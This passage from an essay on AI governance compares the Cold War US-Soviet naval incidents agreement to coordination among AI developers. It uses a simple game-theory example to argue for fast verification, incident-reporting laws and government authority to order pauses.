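| Officers from both navies meet every year to review how the rules are working | A yearly debrief on incidents and near misses |

The agreement lasted through some of the worst years of the Cold War. In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Other changes in relations between the two countries may have contributed to the decline, but the agreement is still strong evidence that bitter rivals can make each other's behaviour more predictable without wanting the same things.

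But the rules worked on a narrow problem. Neither navy wanted an accidental collision, so a captain who understood the other ship's signals had good reason to act on them. The rules were not enough when the two sides wanted different things. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the right to sail there.

Navies also had two advantages that AI developers lack. A captain could see whether the other ship was following the rules, whereas a developer cannot see whether a rival is secretly training a model. Each navy could also give its captains orders, but nobody can yet give orders to all AI developers.

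### What has to come from outside

Verification would give developers some of what the captains had. Suppose two developers have agreed to pause, and each week they score points as in the prisoner's dilemma above. A developer that secretly continues gets 5 points a week instead of 4. Once its rival finds out and resumes work too, it gets only 2. If there is a 10 per cent chance each week that the situation ends for some other reason, cheating is worthwhile only if it would stay hidden for more than about ten weeks.

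The numbers are invented, but they show why fast detection matters. A promise that isn't worth keeping when cheating stays secret can become worth keeping when inspectors would discover cheating within a month. For comparison, Australia first heard from OpenAI about the Medicare breach after almost 12 weeks. Mengesha and colleagues note that there is currently no reliable way to confirm whether a developer has crossed one of its own danger thresholds. Outside evaluators with permanent access to each company could provide one, if the companies could not remove them for reporting bad news.

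Reporting laws can stop developers from staying silent about incidents. California requires the largest developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A 15-day limit in Australia, counted from 12 August, would have brought OpenAI's notification forward by two weeks. California's law would probably not have applied, because its definition of a critical incident is narrow and the reports go to California. A deadline that starts at discovery doesn't make a company look harder for incidents, so a law would also need to require monitoring.

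Some decisions also need an authority that can order a pause. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a government could fine any developer that continues. If the expected fine is worth more than 2 points, pausing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither developer has to predict the other. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught, so if inspectors catch only half of violations, the fine has to be worth more than 4 points. California's maximum penalty of $1 million for each violation would be trivial to a company that could gain billions by continuing.

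Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments need to settle such powers, including who will act and with what resources, well before a threshold is crossed. An order would also avoid much of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the law are not making a private agreement. But a government can enforce an order only on developers within its reach. No authority can enforce one on developers in both the United States and China, so their governments would have to rely, as the two navies did, on a danger that both want to avoid and some way for each to see what the other is doing.
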